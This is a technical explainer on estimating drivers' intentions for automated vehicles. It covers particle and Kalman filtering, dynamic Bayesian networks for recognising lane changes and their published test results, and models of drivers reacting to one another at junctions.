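A particle filter represents the belief with a large set of samples, called particles, instead of a formula. Each particle is one complete guess at the hidden state, such as "changing lane, 22 metres ahead, 13 metres per second". Gustafsson dates the method to 1993 in a tutorial. The algorithm has four steps, shown here with 1,000 particles and the numbers from the worked example.

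1. Sample. The software draws the particles from the initial belief, so about 50 are changing lane and 950 are keeping lane.
2. Move. For each particle it draws a new manoeuvre from the transition table, then a new position and speed from the motion equations for that manoeuvre. About 64 particles are now changing lane.
3. Weight. It gives each particle a weight equal to the probability of the new observation in that particle's state. After a report of drift, the weight is 0.6 for a particle that is changing lane and 0.05 for one that is keeping lane. The lane-changing particles hold 38.4 of the total weight of 85.2, or 45%.
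4. Resample. It draws 1,000 particles from the weighted set, with replacement, and resets the weights to be equal. Likely particles are copied and unlikely ones disappear, leaving about 450 that are changing lane. The software then returns to step 2.

The result agrees with the exact filter. The procedure does not require linear equations or bell curves, and it works with any rule that a program can simulate, including the braking rule with a threshold. This flexibility has made particle filters a common choice for driving networks.

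Using particles introduces random error. With only 100 particles, typically five to eight are changing lane after the move step. The estimated probability of a lane change after one report of drift then ranges from 0.39 to 0.51, while the correct value is 0.45. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many particles.

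### When the right hypothesis has no particles left

Without resampling (step 4), nearly all the weight would soon be on a few particles, and the computer would waste time moving the rest. But resampling also makes the particles less varied. In the worst case, no particle remains near the true state, a failure called particle deprivation. *Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters for Single Object Pose Tracking* (Olson, Pavlasek and colleagues, 2023) lists as causes a poor starting guess, movements that the model does not allow for, and unlucky draws.

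Resampling can eliminate a hypothesis by chance alone. In *Particle Filters and SIR*, lecture notes from a robotics course, Bagnell and Fouhey (2012) describe a stationary robot that could be in either of two identical rooms. The sensors supply no new information, yet after 100 steps of resampling all the particles are in one room. The same can happen with a car waiting at a red light that may go straight on or turn left. Each round of resampling slightly changes the number of particles for each intention at random, and an intention that has lost all its particles cannot return if the model treats intentions as fixed. With 100 particles and simple random resampling at 10 Hz, one of two equally likely intentions loses all its particles after about 14 seconds on average, which is shorter than many red lights.

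The simplest precaution is to resample less often. Li, Sun and colleagues (2013) describe the usual test, the effective sample size, in *Fight sample degeneracy and impoverishment in particle filters*. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. It equals the number of particles when all weights are the same and falls to 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the example, one report of drift reduces it from 1,000 to 286. A common rule is to resample when it falls below half the number of particles, so the software would resample here but not for the cars at the red light.

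In low-variance (or systematic) resampling, the software lines the particles up along a scale, giving each a length equal to its weight, and picks at equal intervals from one random starting point. Any particle with more than the average weight is certain to be picked at least once. Bagnell and Fouhey recommend always using this method.

Another remedy, called roughening, adds a little random noise to the copies to spread them out again. All three precautions are still used together, for example in the 500-particle filter in *Tracking in-silico Lagrangian sensors in a lab-scale stirred tank reactor* (2026), which is not about driving. Noise matters most when the model is deterministic, because identical particles then stay identical (*Adversarial Transform Particle Filters*, 2025). However, noise in position and speed cannot change a particle's manoeuvre, for example from going straight on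 to turning left.

To recover a lost manoeuvre, the software has to add new particles. A transition table does this if it allows changes of manoeuvre. In the worked example, about 2% of the lane-keeping particles begin a lane change in every slice. Where the model has no such transitions, the designer can inject particles from outside. Bagnell and Fouhey call this unprincipled and a last resort, since the injected particles do not follow from the model. Olson and colleagues accept it but try to control the amount, because too many new particles dilute what the filter has learned and too few leave it unable to recover. They trained a neural network to estimate how poorly each particle matches the image, and their filter injects more particles as the mismatch grows. This improved the tracking of household objects that were largely hidden from view, particularly without depth data, but nobody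 has shown that it would help with drivers' intentions.

A very accurate sensor can make a particle filter perform worse. If the particles are spread over two metres and the lidar measures position to within five centimetres, almost all of them receive negligible weight. Murphy describes moving particles while ignoring the new measurement as "guess until you hit". A better method draws each new state from a distribution that takes the measurement into account.

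Murphy also recommends sampling as few variables as possible. If the motion is linear once the manoeuvre is known, each particle needs only a sampled manoeuvre and a Kalman filter that handles position and speed exactly. This method, called the Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, usually needs far fewer particles for the same accuracy.

### One Kalman filter for each combination of intentions

Sampling is unnecessary if the possible intentions are few enough to list. In *Multiple Model Unscented Kalman Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks for Intention Estimation* (2018), Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues from BMW and the Technical University of Munich tried doing without it on a network that they had previously run with a particle filter. They reasoned that the probability distribution is irregular mostly because the drivers' intentions are unknown. Once the intentions are fixed, a single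 bell curve may describe the positions and speeds well enough.

Turning still makes the motion nonlinear, so Schulz and colleagues used the unscented Kalman filter. It represents a bell curve by a few points, called sigma points, with one at the mean and the others in pairs on either side. The software passes each point through the full motion equations and fits a new bell curve to the results. For the same car at 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) in its heading, the rule they chose puts the three sigma points at 0 and ±0.52 radians, with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. After one second, the points are 10, 8.68 and 8.68 metres ahead. Their weighted average is 9.56 metres, which matches the exact answer to two decimal places. The older extended Kalman filter replaces the curved relationship between heading and distance with a straight line, and in its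 basic form it would give 10 metres.

The complete method runs one such filter for every combination of the drivers' intentions. An intention is a route and, where paths cross, the order in which the driver means to pass. In one of the group's examples, car A may go straight on or turn left, while car B may turn right, turn left ahead of A or turn left behind A. That makes six filters, each covering both cars so that B's predicted motion can depend on A's.

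All the combinations start from the first measurement, and each driver's options are equally probable at first. In each slice, every filter moves its sigma points (37 for three vehicles), fits a new bell curve to them and corrects it with the measurement. Then comes the update step from the start of the section, in which the software multiplies each combination's probability by how well its filter predicted that measurement and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probabilities of the intentions need no predict step, because the model assumes that drivers never change their intentions.

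### How the two methods compared

Schulz and colleagues ran both methods on six scenes, some recorded and some simulated, with 15 vehicles in total. The particle filter used low-variance resampling. They approximated the exact answer by averaging ten runs with 100,000 particles each, and scored every estimate by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from that average.

Over the six scenes, the Kalman method was on average more accurate than a particle filter with up to 50,000 particles. The Kalman method's slowest time step took 0.57 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds for the particle filter. The paper examines three of the scenes in detail.

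| Scene | Slowest step, Kalman method | Particles that take about as long | Particles with about the same accuracy | Slowest step, 100,000 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded: a car gives way at a junction, then goes straight on | 0.061 s | 600 | 50,000 | 7.6 s |
| Recorded: a car follows another that slows and turns left | 0.020 s | 300 | more than 100,000 | 5.7 s |
| Simulated: a car turns left without giving way | 0.037 s | 200 | 40,000 | 22 s |

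The methods also differed in how much their estimates varied between runs. With few particles, the particle filter gave visibly different probabilities for the same driver's route across ten runs on the same recording. The Kalman method uses no random draws, so it gives the same answer every time, which makes it easier to test and approve. Fixing the random numbers would make a particle filter repeatable too, as Bagnell and Fouhey suggest, but the answer would still depend on which numbers the engineer chose.

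Six scenes are a small sample, and the score measures only how closely each method reproduces the model's own answer, so both methods could score perfectly and still be wrong about the driver. The times come from unoptimised code on a desktop processor, but 0.57 seconds is still too slow for a network that runs at 10 Hz. Discarding improbable combinations would have saved time, but Schulz and colleagues switched that option off to keep the comparison fair.

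The method's main weakness is that it needs a separate filter for every combination of the drivers' options. Five drivers with three options each require 243 filters, and ten require 59,049. The same exponential growth makes exact calculation impractical. An engineer can always reduce the number of particles to fit the time available, with some loss of accuracy, but the traffic scene determines the number of filters.

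The software keeps every combination, so it can recover when a driver changes plan, but because it assumes fixed intentions, it does so only after the new evidence has outweighed all the old. Schulz and colleagues point to the interacting multiple model filter as a way to allow for such changes. Before each step, it blends the bell curves according to the probabilities of switching between manoeuvres, so three manoeuvres need only three filters instead of the nine needed to follow every switch from one slice to the next.

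## How does a network recognise a lane change from motion, road and traffic?

Filtering works the same way whatever variables a time slice contains, so how well a network recognises a lane change depends largely on which variables its designers choose and how they connect them. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network for Vehicle Maneuver Prediction in Highway Driving Scenarios* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2019) combines information about the target vehicle's motion, the lanes around it and the nearby traffic. The ego vehicle runs one copy of the network for each vehicle it detects.

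Each time slice has 14 variables in three layers. The first layer is causal evidence, the conditions that make a manoeuvre possible or attractive, such as a slow lorry ahead and a free lane alongside. The second is the manoeuvre itself, and the third is diagnostic evidence, the signs that a manoeuvre produces, such as movement towards the lane line.

| Layer | Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
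| Causal evidence | Lane to the left, lane to the right (2 variables) | yes, no |
| Causal evidence | Curvature of the lane | two or three levels |
| Causal evidence | Vehicle ahead in the same lane | none, slower, as fast or faster |
| Causal evidence | Nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each neighbouring lane (4 variables) | none, slower, as fast or faster |
| Causal evidence | Class of the target vehicle | motorcycle, lorry, car |
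| Manoeuvre | Manoeuvre | left change, right change, lane keeping |
| Diagnostic evidence | Turn indicator or brake lights | on, off |
| Diagnostic evidence | Direction of sideways movement | left, right |
| Diagnostic evidence | Heading relative to the road | straight, left, right |
| Diagnostic evidence | Distance to the lane lines | near the left, near the right, neither |

The network has no variable for the vehicle directly behind the target vehicle, because Li and colleagues assume that it does not affect the manoeuvre. This assumption is doubtful on roads where drivers move over to let faster traffic past.

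### Why causes point in and symptoms point out

All the causes are parents of the manoeuvre, so its conditional probability table can give a different probability for each combination of them. For instance, a slow car ahead is a reason to move left only if there is a left lane with room in it. If the arrows ran from the manoeuvre to each cause instead, the model would treat the slow car and the free lane as separate clues and would not capture how they interact.

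Each symptom is a child of the manoeuvre node and has its own small probability table. One table, for example, gives the share of left changes in which the car is near the left line. Small tables need little data, but using them assumes that the symptoms are independent once the manoeuvre is known. Heading and sideways movement are not, because a car that points left also moves left. If each of these two symptoms were eight times as likely during a left change as during lane keeping, observing both would make the network multiply the odds of a left change by 64, even though the second symptom adds almost no information to the first.

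Arrows also run from the symptoms in one slice to the manoeuvre in the next, because a car's motion affects what its driver does next. For example, a driver whose car is 30 centimetres from the line and angled towards it will probably continue the lane change. Without these arrows, the chance of continuing would be the same wherever the car was in its lane.

They have two drawbacks. At ten slices per second, the symptoms hardly change from one slice to the next, so the network counts the same drift twice, once as a reason for the new manoeuvre and once as a symptom of it. The manoeuvre's table also becomes very large. If every cause is a direct parent, the table needs a row for each of 48,600 situations, even without curvature and lights, which the test data lacked. Li and colleagues filled the tables by counting cases (maximum-likelihood learning) and added a small artificial count to prevent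 zeros. For situations that are rare or absent in the recordings, the probabilities come mostly from that added count.

### Two slices, and no longer memory

Let C stand for all the causes in a slice, M for the manoeuvre and D for all the symptoms. The probability of everything in two neighbouring slices is

P(Cₜ₋₁) × P(Mₜ₋₁ | Cₜ₋₁) × P(Dₜ₋₁ | Mₜ₋₁) × P(Cₜ) × P(Mₜ | Cₜ, Mₜ₋₁, Dₜ₋₁) × P(Dₜ | Mₜ)

The sensors supply C and D for both slices. To find the current manoeuvre, the software adds up this product over the three values of Mₜ₋₁, then rescales the results for the three values of Mₜ so that they sum to 1. The factors P(Cₜ₋₁) and P(Cₜ) are the same for every manoeuvre and cancel out.

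The filter in the previous section carries a belief forward, but this calculation starts afresh each time with P(Mₜ₋₁ | Cₜ₋₁), so anything that happened more than one slice ago has no effect.

In the previous section's invented example, the filter gave a lane change a probability of 0.64 after two reports of drift and one of no drift. A two-slice calculation that ignores the first report, and gives a lane change a prior probability of 0.05 in the second slice, gives 0.19. Li and colleagues kept to two slices because computation grows with the number of slices. That is true if the software unrolls the network and recalculates everything, but a filter over the same template does a fixed amount of work for each new slice.

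A confirmation window outside the network partly compensates for the missing memory. At each step the software picks the most probable manoeuvre. It reports a lane change only if it has picked that same lane change at every step in the past second, and otherwise it reports lane keeping. Longer windows gave fewer false alarms but missed more lane changes, and one second gave the best balance on these recordings. The window can suppress brief errors, but it cannot accumulate weak evidence as a filter does, because it keeps only the most probable manoeuvre from each step and discards the probabilities.

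### From measurements to two or three values

The tables hold only discrete values, so a car counts as near a lane line if it is within 0.5 metres of the line on one test road, or 0.7 metres on the other. Its heading counts as straight if it is within half a degree or one degree of the road's direction, depending on the recording. At 10 metres per second, a car angled one degree from the road moves sideways at about 17 centimetres per second.

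Li and colleagues chose these thresholds using a score called strength of influence, which is the average distance between one variable's probability distributions when a connected variable takes different values. According to Ratnapinda and Druzdzel (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Costs and Benefits of Simplifying Bayesian Networks*, the score is a standard feature of GeNIe, the software Li and colleagues used.

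In the first recording from one of the roads, the score for distance to the line was 0.51 with a threshold of 0.3 metres, 0.55 with 0.5 metres and 0.35 with 1.1 metres. A peak would be expected, because the variable misses most of the approach to the line if the threshold is too small, and counts vehicles keeping their lane as near the line if it is too large.

If the threshold is 0.5 metres, a car that drifts from 1.5 to 0.6 metres from the line stays in the "neither" category, so this variable does not capture the approach. Sideways movement has only two values, left and right, so sensor noise determines which one a car driving perfectly straight gets.

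Finer categories retain more information but enlarge the tables. Weiser used information theory to choose the boundaries in *Probabilistische Vorhersage von Fahrstreifenwechseln für hochautomatisiertes Fahren auf Autobahnen*, a 2017 dissertation based on real driving on German motorways. A hybrid network can instead keep some variables continuous. *Learning Lane Change Behavior to Enable Situation Awareness for Automated Driving* describes one for inferring lane-change intentions.

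### The test on two Californian motorways

The test data came from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle trajectories that the US Federal Highway Administration recorded with cameras above the road. It included three 15-minute recordings from each of two sites, about 500 metres of Interstate 80 near San Francisco and about 640 metres of US-101 in Los Angeles. The positions were recorded ten times a second and were very noisy, so Li and colleagues first smoothed them with a Savitzky-Golay filter. This filter normally uses later positions as well as earlier ones. If they applied it that way, the network had slightly better data than a vehicle could have in real time.

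They learned the tables from a random 80% of the lane-changing vehicles and compared the network with five other methods. One was an earlier static Bayesian network with newly learned tables. Another used model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of future motion. The other three were a recurrent neural network, a hidden Markov model and a set of rules, for which the comparison gives neither precision nor recall.

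Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of lane changes the method detects, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The warning time runs from the first prediction of a lane change until the vehicle crosses the line.

| Method | Site | Precision | Recall | F1 | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Bayesian network | I-80 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 2.39 s |
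| Dynamic Bayesian network | US-101 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 5.11 s |
| Model predictive control | I-80 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 4.39 s |
| Model predictive control | US-101 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 4.73 s |
| Static Bayesian network | both | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.03 s |

The dynamic network's headline results are averages over the two sites: a recall of 0.94, an F1 of 0.795 and a warning of 3.75 seconds. The recall and F1 together imply a precision of

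0.795 × 0.94 / (2 × 0.94 − 0.795) ≈ 0.69

This is close to the precision at each site, so about three in ten alarms were false. Li and colleagues describe their F1 as the highest, but the control-based method also averages 0.795 and gives a longer average warning of 4.56 seconds. It raised far fewer false alarms but missed more lane changes.

The dynamic network clearly did better than the static one, but it also used more variables, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from linking the time slices.

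The average warning of 3.75 seconds describes neither site well, because one had less than half the warning time of the other. The measurement also favours early alarms, since a false alarm can count as five seconds of warning if the driver happens to decide five seconds later to change lane in the same direction.

### Did the test include drivers who stayed in lane?

Only 1,851 of the 5,678 vehicles recorded on I-80 changed lane, and 753 of the 4,824 on US-101. The learning set contained only vehicles that changed lane, and the published figures suggest that the test set did too.

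For every 100 lane changes on I-80, a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.73 mean 99 correct alarms, one miss and about 37 false alarms. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions that a driver is staying in lane. If none of those lane-keeping decisions were correct, the accuracy would be 99 / 137 ≈ 0.72, which matches the reported value. The same calculation for US-101 gives 0.63, which also matches.

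Either the test contained almost no lane-keeping cases, or the network got almost none of them right. The first explanation fits the study's design better. But the accuracy figures imply about 87 correct lane-keeping decisions per 100 lane changes for the control-based method and about 50 for the static network, so the methods may not have been given the same test.

In ordinary traffic, most nearby drivers are keeping their lane, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. Suppose the network detects 670 of the 753 lane changes on US-101. Its precision of 0.68 then implies about 315 false alarms. If one in ten of the 4,071 other vehicles also triggered a false alarm, the precision would fall to 0.48, and more than half of the braking by an ego vehicle that responded to every alarm would be needless. The real rate could be lower or higher than one in ten.

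Training only on drivers who change lane makes this worse, because the network then overestimates how common lane changes are. On US-101, drivers in the training set were about six times as likely to change lane as drivers overall. Balanced accuracy, which Kılınç and colleagues used, would reveal such a problem.

### Why did neighbouring vehicles have so little influence?

Neighbouring vehicles had far less influence in this network than the target vehicle's own motion, even though drivers look for a gap before they change lane. Li and colleagues call the difference almost tenfold, but their detailed scores differ by more than thirtyfold in every recording. At the chosen thresholds, heading and distance to the line scored about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.006 to 0.017 for the traffic variables.

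Congestion is one possible explanation. The recordings come from rush hour, when nearly every driver has other vehicles close by in both neighbouring lanes. The presence of these vehicles hardly varies, so it cannot explain why some drivers change lane and others do not. Small differences in speed are also brief in slow traffic and may mean little to the driver.

The coarse categories may also have lost much of the information. On I-80, the network took account of vehicles up to 100 metres away in the neighbouring lanes, but recorded only whether the nearest one was slower than the target vehicle. A car five metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second will draw level in half a second. One 95 metres behind and closing at 0.5 metres per second will take more than three minutes. Both count as a faster vehicle behind, although only the first makes a lane change dangerous.

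The score may exaggerate the difference. The traffic variables are parents of the manoeuvre variable, which is lane keeping nearly all the time, so even a large relative change in the share of time spent changing lane is a small shift in probability. A score of 0.012 corresponds to a shift of about 0.8 percentage points. If drivers spend 3% of the time changing lane, that shift would alter the share by more than a quarter. The labelling also favours distance to the line. Only the half metre on either side of the line is labelled as a lane change, so the distance gives nearly the same information as the label.

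A more direct test would be to remove the traffic variables and measure how much worse the predictions become. Ratnapinda and Druzdzel removed arrows from networks for six datasets unrelated to driving. Removing arrows that scored below 0.2 hardly reduced accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply once they began removing arrows around the variable to be predicted. The neighbours' arrows point directly to the manoeuvre, so a low score does not prove that they can be removed safely.

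Other studies rank the evidence differently. In *A Combined Model- and Learning-Based Framework for Interaction-Aware Maneuver Prediction* (Bahram, Hubmann and colleagues, 2016), adding simulations of how drivers respond to one another significantly improved a Bayesian network's predictions. *Effects of feature selection on lane change maneuver recognition* analysed 1,375 lane changes and found that common measures of sideways motion, such as yaw rate and lateral acceleration, were not strong indicators. The low scores in the NGSIM test are therefore weak evidence that neighbouring vehicles don't matter. To separate the effect of congestion from that of coarse categories, researchers would need to repeat the test in free-flowing traffic and describe each gap by the time until it closes.

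### Reusing one fragment for every pair of vehicles

Some years earlier, engineers at the carmaker Daimler had built a network that kept more of this detail. *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks for Detection of Lane Change Maneuvers* (Kasper, Weidl and colleagues, 2012) describes how they assembled it from reusable fragments. In an object-oriented Bayesian network, the designer defines a fragment once, with its variables and probabilities, and inserts it wherever the same pattern occurs, so changing the definition changes every copy.

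The central fragment estimates whether a vehicle is about to cross a particular lane line. It uses the vehicle's position and motion relative to that line, so it works for both the left and right lines. Two copies, one for each line, show whether the vehicle is moving left, moving right or following its lane.

Two vehicles can combine these movements in nine ways. The second vehicle can be to the left of the first, to its right or in front, which makes 27 possible manoeuvres. For example, if the second vehicle is on the left and moving right while the first follows its lane, the second is cutting in. Adding a vehicle requires more copies of the fragments but no new design work. However, the network models vehicles only in pairs, so it does not represent one car cutting in because another has just forced it out of its lane.

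The crossing fragment combines three estimates. The first is based on the vehicle's distance from the line and its sideways speed. The second comes from fitting a smooth lane-change curve to the vehicle's recent positions and calculating when the curve will cross the line. The third uses a grid that divides the space around the vehicle into eight cells, and estimates when each cell will become occupied or free. The grid uses both distance and relative speed, so it can distinguish the two approaching cars in the example above.

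Sensor error has its own variables. The true distance and the size of the error are both parents of the measured distance, so an uncertain reading counts for less. Distance is divided into steps of 0.1 metres and speed into steps of 0.1 metres per second, whereas the NGSIM network uses two or three values.

*Surrounding-aware, Early and Accurate Recognition of Maneuvers in Real Highway Traffic* (Weidl, 2018) gives a simplified example in which distance and sideways speed are parents of the estimate. The arrows run from the evidence to the manoeuvre, whereas in the network of Li and colleagues they run from the manoeuvre to its symptoms.

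| Probability that a crossing is likely | Moving towards the line | Moving straight | Moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the line | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Far from the line | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the sensors show that a car is moving towards the line but its distance is unknown, and both distances are equally probable, the network averages 1.0 and 0.3 to get 0.65.

An engineer can write such a table by hand. It covers distance and speed together, so the network does not count them as independent clues. In the full network, Kasper and colleagues replaced the hand-written entries with smooth S-shaped functions. The drawback is that the numbers no longer describe how often drivers who change lane show a given behaviour, so engineers cannot use Bayes' rule to adjust them when lane changes become more or less common.

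### Tests on the road

Kasper and colleagues ran the network on an experimental car for about twelve hours. Of 968 recorded manoeuvres, it classified 812 correctly, missed 114 and gave false positives for 42. On average, it recognised a manoeuvre 0.6 seconds before the car's adaptive cruise control registered that another vehicle had become relevant or was no longer relevant.

Software scored the network automatically from the order of its own outputs. If the outputs indicated that the car was following another vehicle, then that that vehicle was leaving the lane, then that the car was still following it, the software counted a false positive. This method can score a whole day's driving, but it misses errors that produce a plausible sequence.

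The network then had to fit a production car's control unit. In *Optimizing Bayesian Networks for Recognition of Driving Maneuvers*, Weidl, Madsen and colleagues (2014) reduced the working memory it needed from 5.9 megabytes to 176 kilobytes. They cut the number of values per variable from 32 to 16, made the intervals uneven and replaced many tables with formulas. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that discretising does little harm when the intervals are well chosen and there are more than two or three of them. The average computing time for a pair of vehicles fell from 1.27 to 0.72 milliseconds, still well above the target of 0.15.

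All these versions were static. Weidl, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Situation Awareness and Early Recognition of Traffic Maneuvers*, added a two-slice version in which distance and speed in one slice predict their values in the next. They also added evidence about traffic, chiefly whether the target vehicle was closing on a slower one. They tested the networks on 236 recorded lane changes and 100 sequences without one.

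| Network | Lane changes recognised (of 236) | False alarms | Average warning before crossing | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original static network | 231 | 7 | 1.11 s | 1.05 ms |
| Static, with traffic evidence | 222 | 13 | 1.11 s | 1.46 ms |
| Dynamic, with traffic evidence | 226 | 19 | 1.11 s | 4.06 ms |

The second and third networks differ mainly in whether they link the time slices, so comparing them shows the effect of time more clearly than the NGSIM comparison does. The dynamic version recognised four more lane changes, raised six more false alarms and gave no earlier warning on average. The extra slice may have added so little because sideways speed already reflects the recent past.

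Some warnings came much earlier than the average. In one sequence, the dynamic network predicted a cut-in 6.7 seconds before the car crossed the line, because the car was closing on a slower vehicle. In free-flowing traffic, a slower vehicle ahead can therefore indicate a lane change before any sideways movement begins. But a driver who catches up with a lorry may decide to stay behind it, so the network can correctly identify a reason to change lane and still predict a lane change that doesn't happen.

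A later comparison on 350 sequences, half of them lane changes, shows the same trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. Weidl reports that a dynamic network with the engineers' structure and some learned parameters recognised 98.9% of the lane changes and all of the lane-keeping sequences, with an average warning of 1.13 seconds. A dynamic naive Bayes network, which treats all the evidence as independent given the manoeuvre, did better on the lane changes, recognising 99.4% of them with 2.13 seconds of warning, but it recognised only 55.2% of the lane-keeping sequences.

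## How does a network represent drivers reacting to one another?

The lane-change networks in the previous section treat nearby vehicles as conditions that affect the target vehicle's driver. Liebner and colleagues do much the same at junctions. Their model uses the measured distance and speed of the car in front to calculate how the driver behind would respond, but it does not predict what the car in front will do next. With this design, the ego vehicle runs a separate copy of the network for each target vehicle, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

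The alternative to separate networks is a joint network that contains the intentions and motion of every vehicle in the scene. It takes far more computing, but it avoids two problems with separate networks.

Separate forecasts for each driver can contradict one another. Suppose cars A and B reach a narrow crossing together, neither has priority, and each driver is as likely to go as to wait. Two separate networks would each give a probability of 0.5 that their car goes. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.25 that both cars go, although drivers nearly always settle who goes first. A joint network can give a probability close to zero that both go.

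Separate networks also miss interactions that have not started yet. *Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Behavior Prediction in Urban Environments* (Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car approaching a roundabout while another car drives around it. The second car may leave at the next exit or stay on, and if it stays, the first will have to slow down. A network that uses only the second car's present position and speed gives the same forecast in both cases.

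### Why mutual influence creates a cycle

A Bayesian network cannot contain a cycle between two drivers' decisions, because multiplying one factor per variable would no longer give valid probabilities. For example, suppose each driver at the crossing goes with probability 0.9 if the other waits and 0.1 if the other goes. The product is 0.81 for each of the two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits, and 0.01 for each of the outcomes in which both go or both wait. These products sum to 1.64, but probabilities must sum to 1.

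| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| A waits | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The products add up to 1.64, but the probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 1. Dividing each product by 1.64 corrects the total but changes the drivers' behaviour. The probability that A goes when B waits becomes 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, instead of the 0.9 that the engineer specified.

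Time slices offer a way out, because a driver can respond only to what the other car has already done. In the network of Schulz and colleagues, a driver's action depends on that driver's own intentions, the map, and the current positions and speeds of all the vehicles. No arrow joins one driver's action or intention directly to another's. For vehicle i, each time step contributes the factors

P(actionᵢ in slice t | intentionᵢ, all positions and speeds in slice t) × P(stateᵢ in slice t+1 | stateᵢ and actionᵢ in slice t)

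where the state is the vehicle's position, heading and speed. Suppose that A brakes in slice 10. A is slower in slice 11, so B's driver brakes too. B is then slower in slice 12, and A's driver can respond to that. With slices 0.2 seconds apart, the influence has travelled from A to B and back in 0.4 seconds, and every arrow still points forward in time. Within a slice, the software can also calculate each vehicle's next step separately.

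However, these simulated drivers respond much faster than the 0.75-second reaction time that Talluri and colleagues assumed.

### Linking intentions to the rules of the road

*Modelling Dynamic Scenes at Unsignalised Road Intersections* (Lefèvre, Laugier and colleagues, 2011) represents how drivers influence one another within a single moment at junctions without traffic lights. Each vehicle has one variable for whether its driver intends to yield and another for whether the situation requires the driver to yield.

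To estimate the need to yield, the software calculates when the car will reach its stopping point and when each car with priority will reach the place where the two paths cross. It then estimates the probability that each gap is long enough for the driver to go first. The shortest gap determines the result, so if two gaps are long enough with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the need to yield is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

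The intention affects the car's speed, and the speeds of all the cars determine the need to yield, so an arrow from this need to the intention would complete a cycle. Lefèvre and colleagues instead made the need and the intention parents of a third variable, which is true when the two agree. The software sets this variable to true, as though a sensor had observed it, to express the assumption that drivers tend to obey the rules.

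In one scene, a car pulls away from a stop sign while another approaches fast from the right on the priority road. Turning left would take the first car across the second car's path, but turning right would not. If the software interprets each car separately, it assigns the two turns equal probability and warns of a collision.

Some invented numbers show what the extra variables contribute. Let the need to yield be 0.95 for a left turn and 0.05 for a right turn. Drivers pull away like this with probability 0.9 if they do not intend to yield and 0.1 if they do. The software adds up only the cases in which intention and need agree:

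- left turn: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14
- right turn: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The probability of a left turn falls from 0.5 to 0.14, so the false alarm disappears. If traffic also made the right turn unsafe, both sums would be 0.14, the two turns would again be equally likely, and the model would correctly predict a high risk of collision.

However, the model responds more slowly to a driver who turns left without giving way, because it assigns this a low probability until the car's position and heading make it obvious. The 2011 model also had no links between time slices and came with no test results. The same group later developed it into a dynamic network, described in a later section, that compares drivers' intentions with what the rules lead others to expect.

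### Describing the scene from each driver's position

In 2010, Gindele, Brechtel and Dillmann presented a joint dynamic Bayesian network in which each driver's behaviour depended on a summary of the traffic around that driver, called the context. This kept the model simpler than one with a separate dependency for every pair of vehicles. They tested it on simulated motorway traffic.

*Learning Driver Behavior Models from Traffic Observations for Decision Making and Planning* (Gindele, Brechtel and Dillmann, 2015) extended the approach to a hierarchy of decisions. *Learning Behavior Models for Interpreting and Predicting Traffic Situations* (Gindele, 2014) describes such a hierarchy in detail.

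| Level | What it represents | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The next region of road the driver wants to reach, such as a junction exit | When the driver reaches it or can no longer reach it |
| Route | A sequence of lane segments leading to the goal | When the driver moves on to another segment or leaves the route |
| Action | Acceleration and rate of turn | In every slice |

The goals are only a short way ahead. As Gindele points out, a car's turn at a junction reveals little about whether it is going to the nearest shopping centre or to Berlin.

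The context includes the driver's lane, the features of the planned route and the driver's relation to every other vehicle. It records, for example, the distance between two vehicles, which of them has right of way, whether their routes merge or cross, and how soon they will meet. Let X stand for the vehicles' states, G for goals, R for routes, C for context and A for actions. If the details of lane matching and of when a goal or route ends are left aside, the probability of a slice given the previous one is

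P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) × P(Gₜ | Xₜ, Gₜ₋₁) × P(Rₜ | Xₜ, Cₜ₋₁, Gₜ, Rₜ₋₁) × P(Cₜ | Xₜ, Rₜ, Aₜ₋₁) × P(Aₜ | Xₜ, Cₜ, Rₜ, Aₜ₋₁)

Traffic can influence the route as well as the action. A route that includes overtaking on the wrong side of the road is normally unlikely, but becomes more likely when the driver is stuck behind a much slower vehicle. The route depends on the traffic relations in the previous slice, Cₜ₋₁, because the current relations depend on the routes, so using them would create another cycle.

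The context includes other drivers' planned routes, so each simulated driver acts as though they know where the others are going. Schulz and colleagues instead assume that drivers do not know one another's routes. Real drivers are somewhere in between, because they can often guess another driver's route from an indicator or a change of speed.

In *Estimation of Multivehicle Dynamics by Considering Contextual Information*, Agamennoni, Nieto and Nebot (2012) also estimate the states of all the vehicles together. Each vehicle has a discrete context class as well as a position and speed. Their method's memory use grows only linearly with the number of vehicles, so the method cannot store a separate probability for every combination of classes. They tested it on recordings from a group of real vehicles interacting with one another.

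### Drivers who have not noticed the ego vehicle

In the models described so far, drivers know where the other vehicles are. Hamlet and Crane dropped this assumption in a network for the ego vehicle and one other car. It contains a variable for where the other driver thinks the ego vehicle is. This variable is empty until the driver has a clear view and notices the ego vehicle, after which it holds a slightly inaccurate estimate of its position and motion. (Hamlet and Crane call this the driver's belief. It is a single guess, unlike the belief in filtering, which is a probability distribution.)

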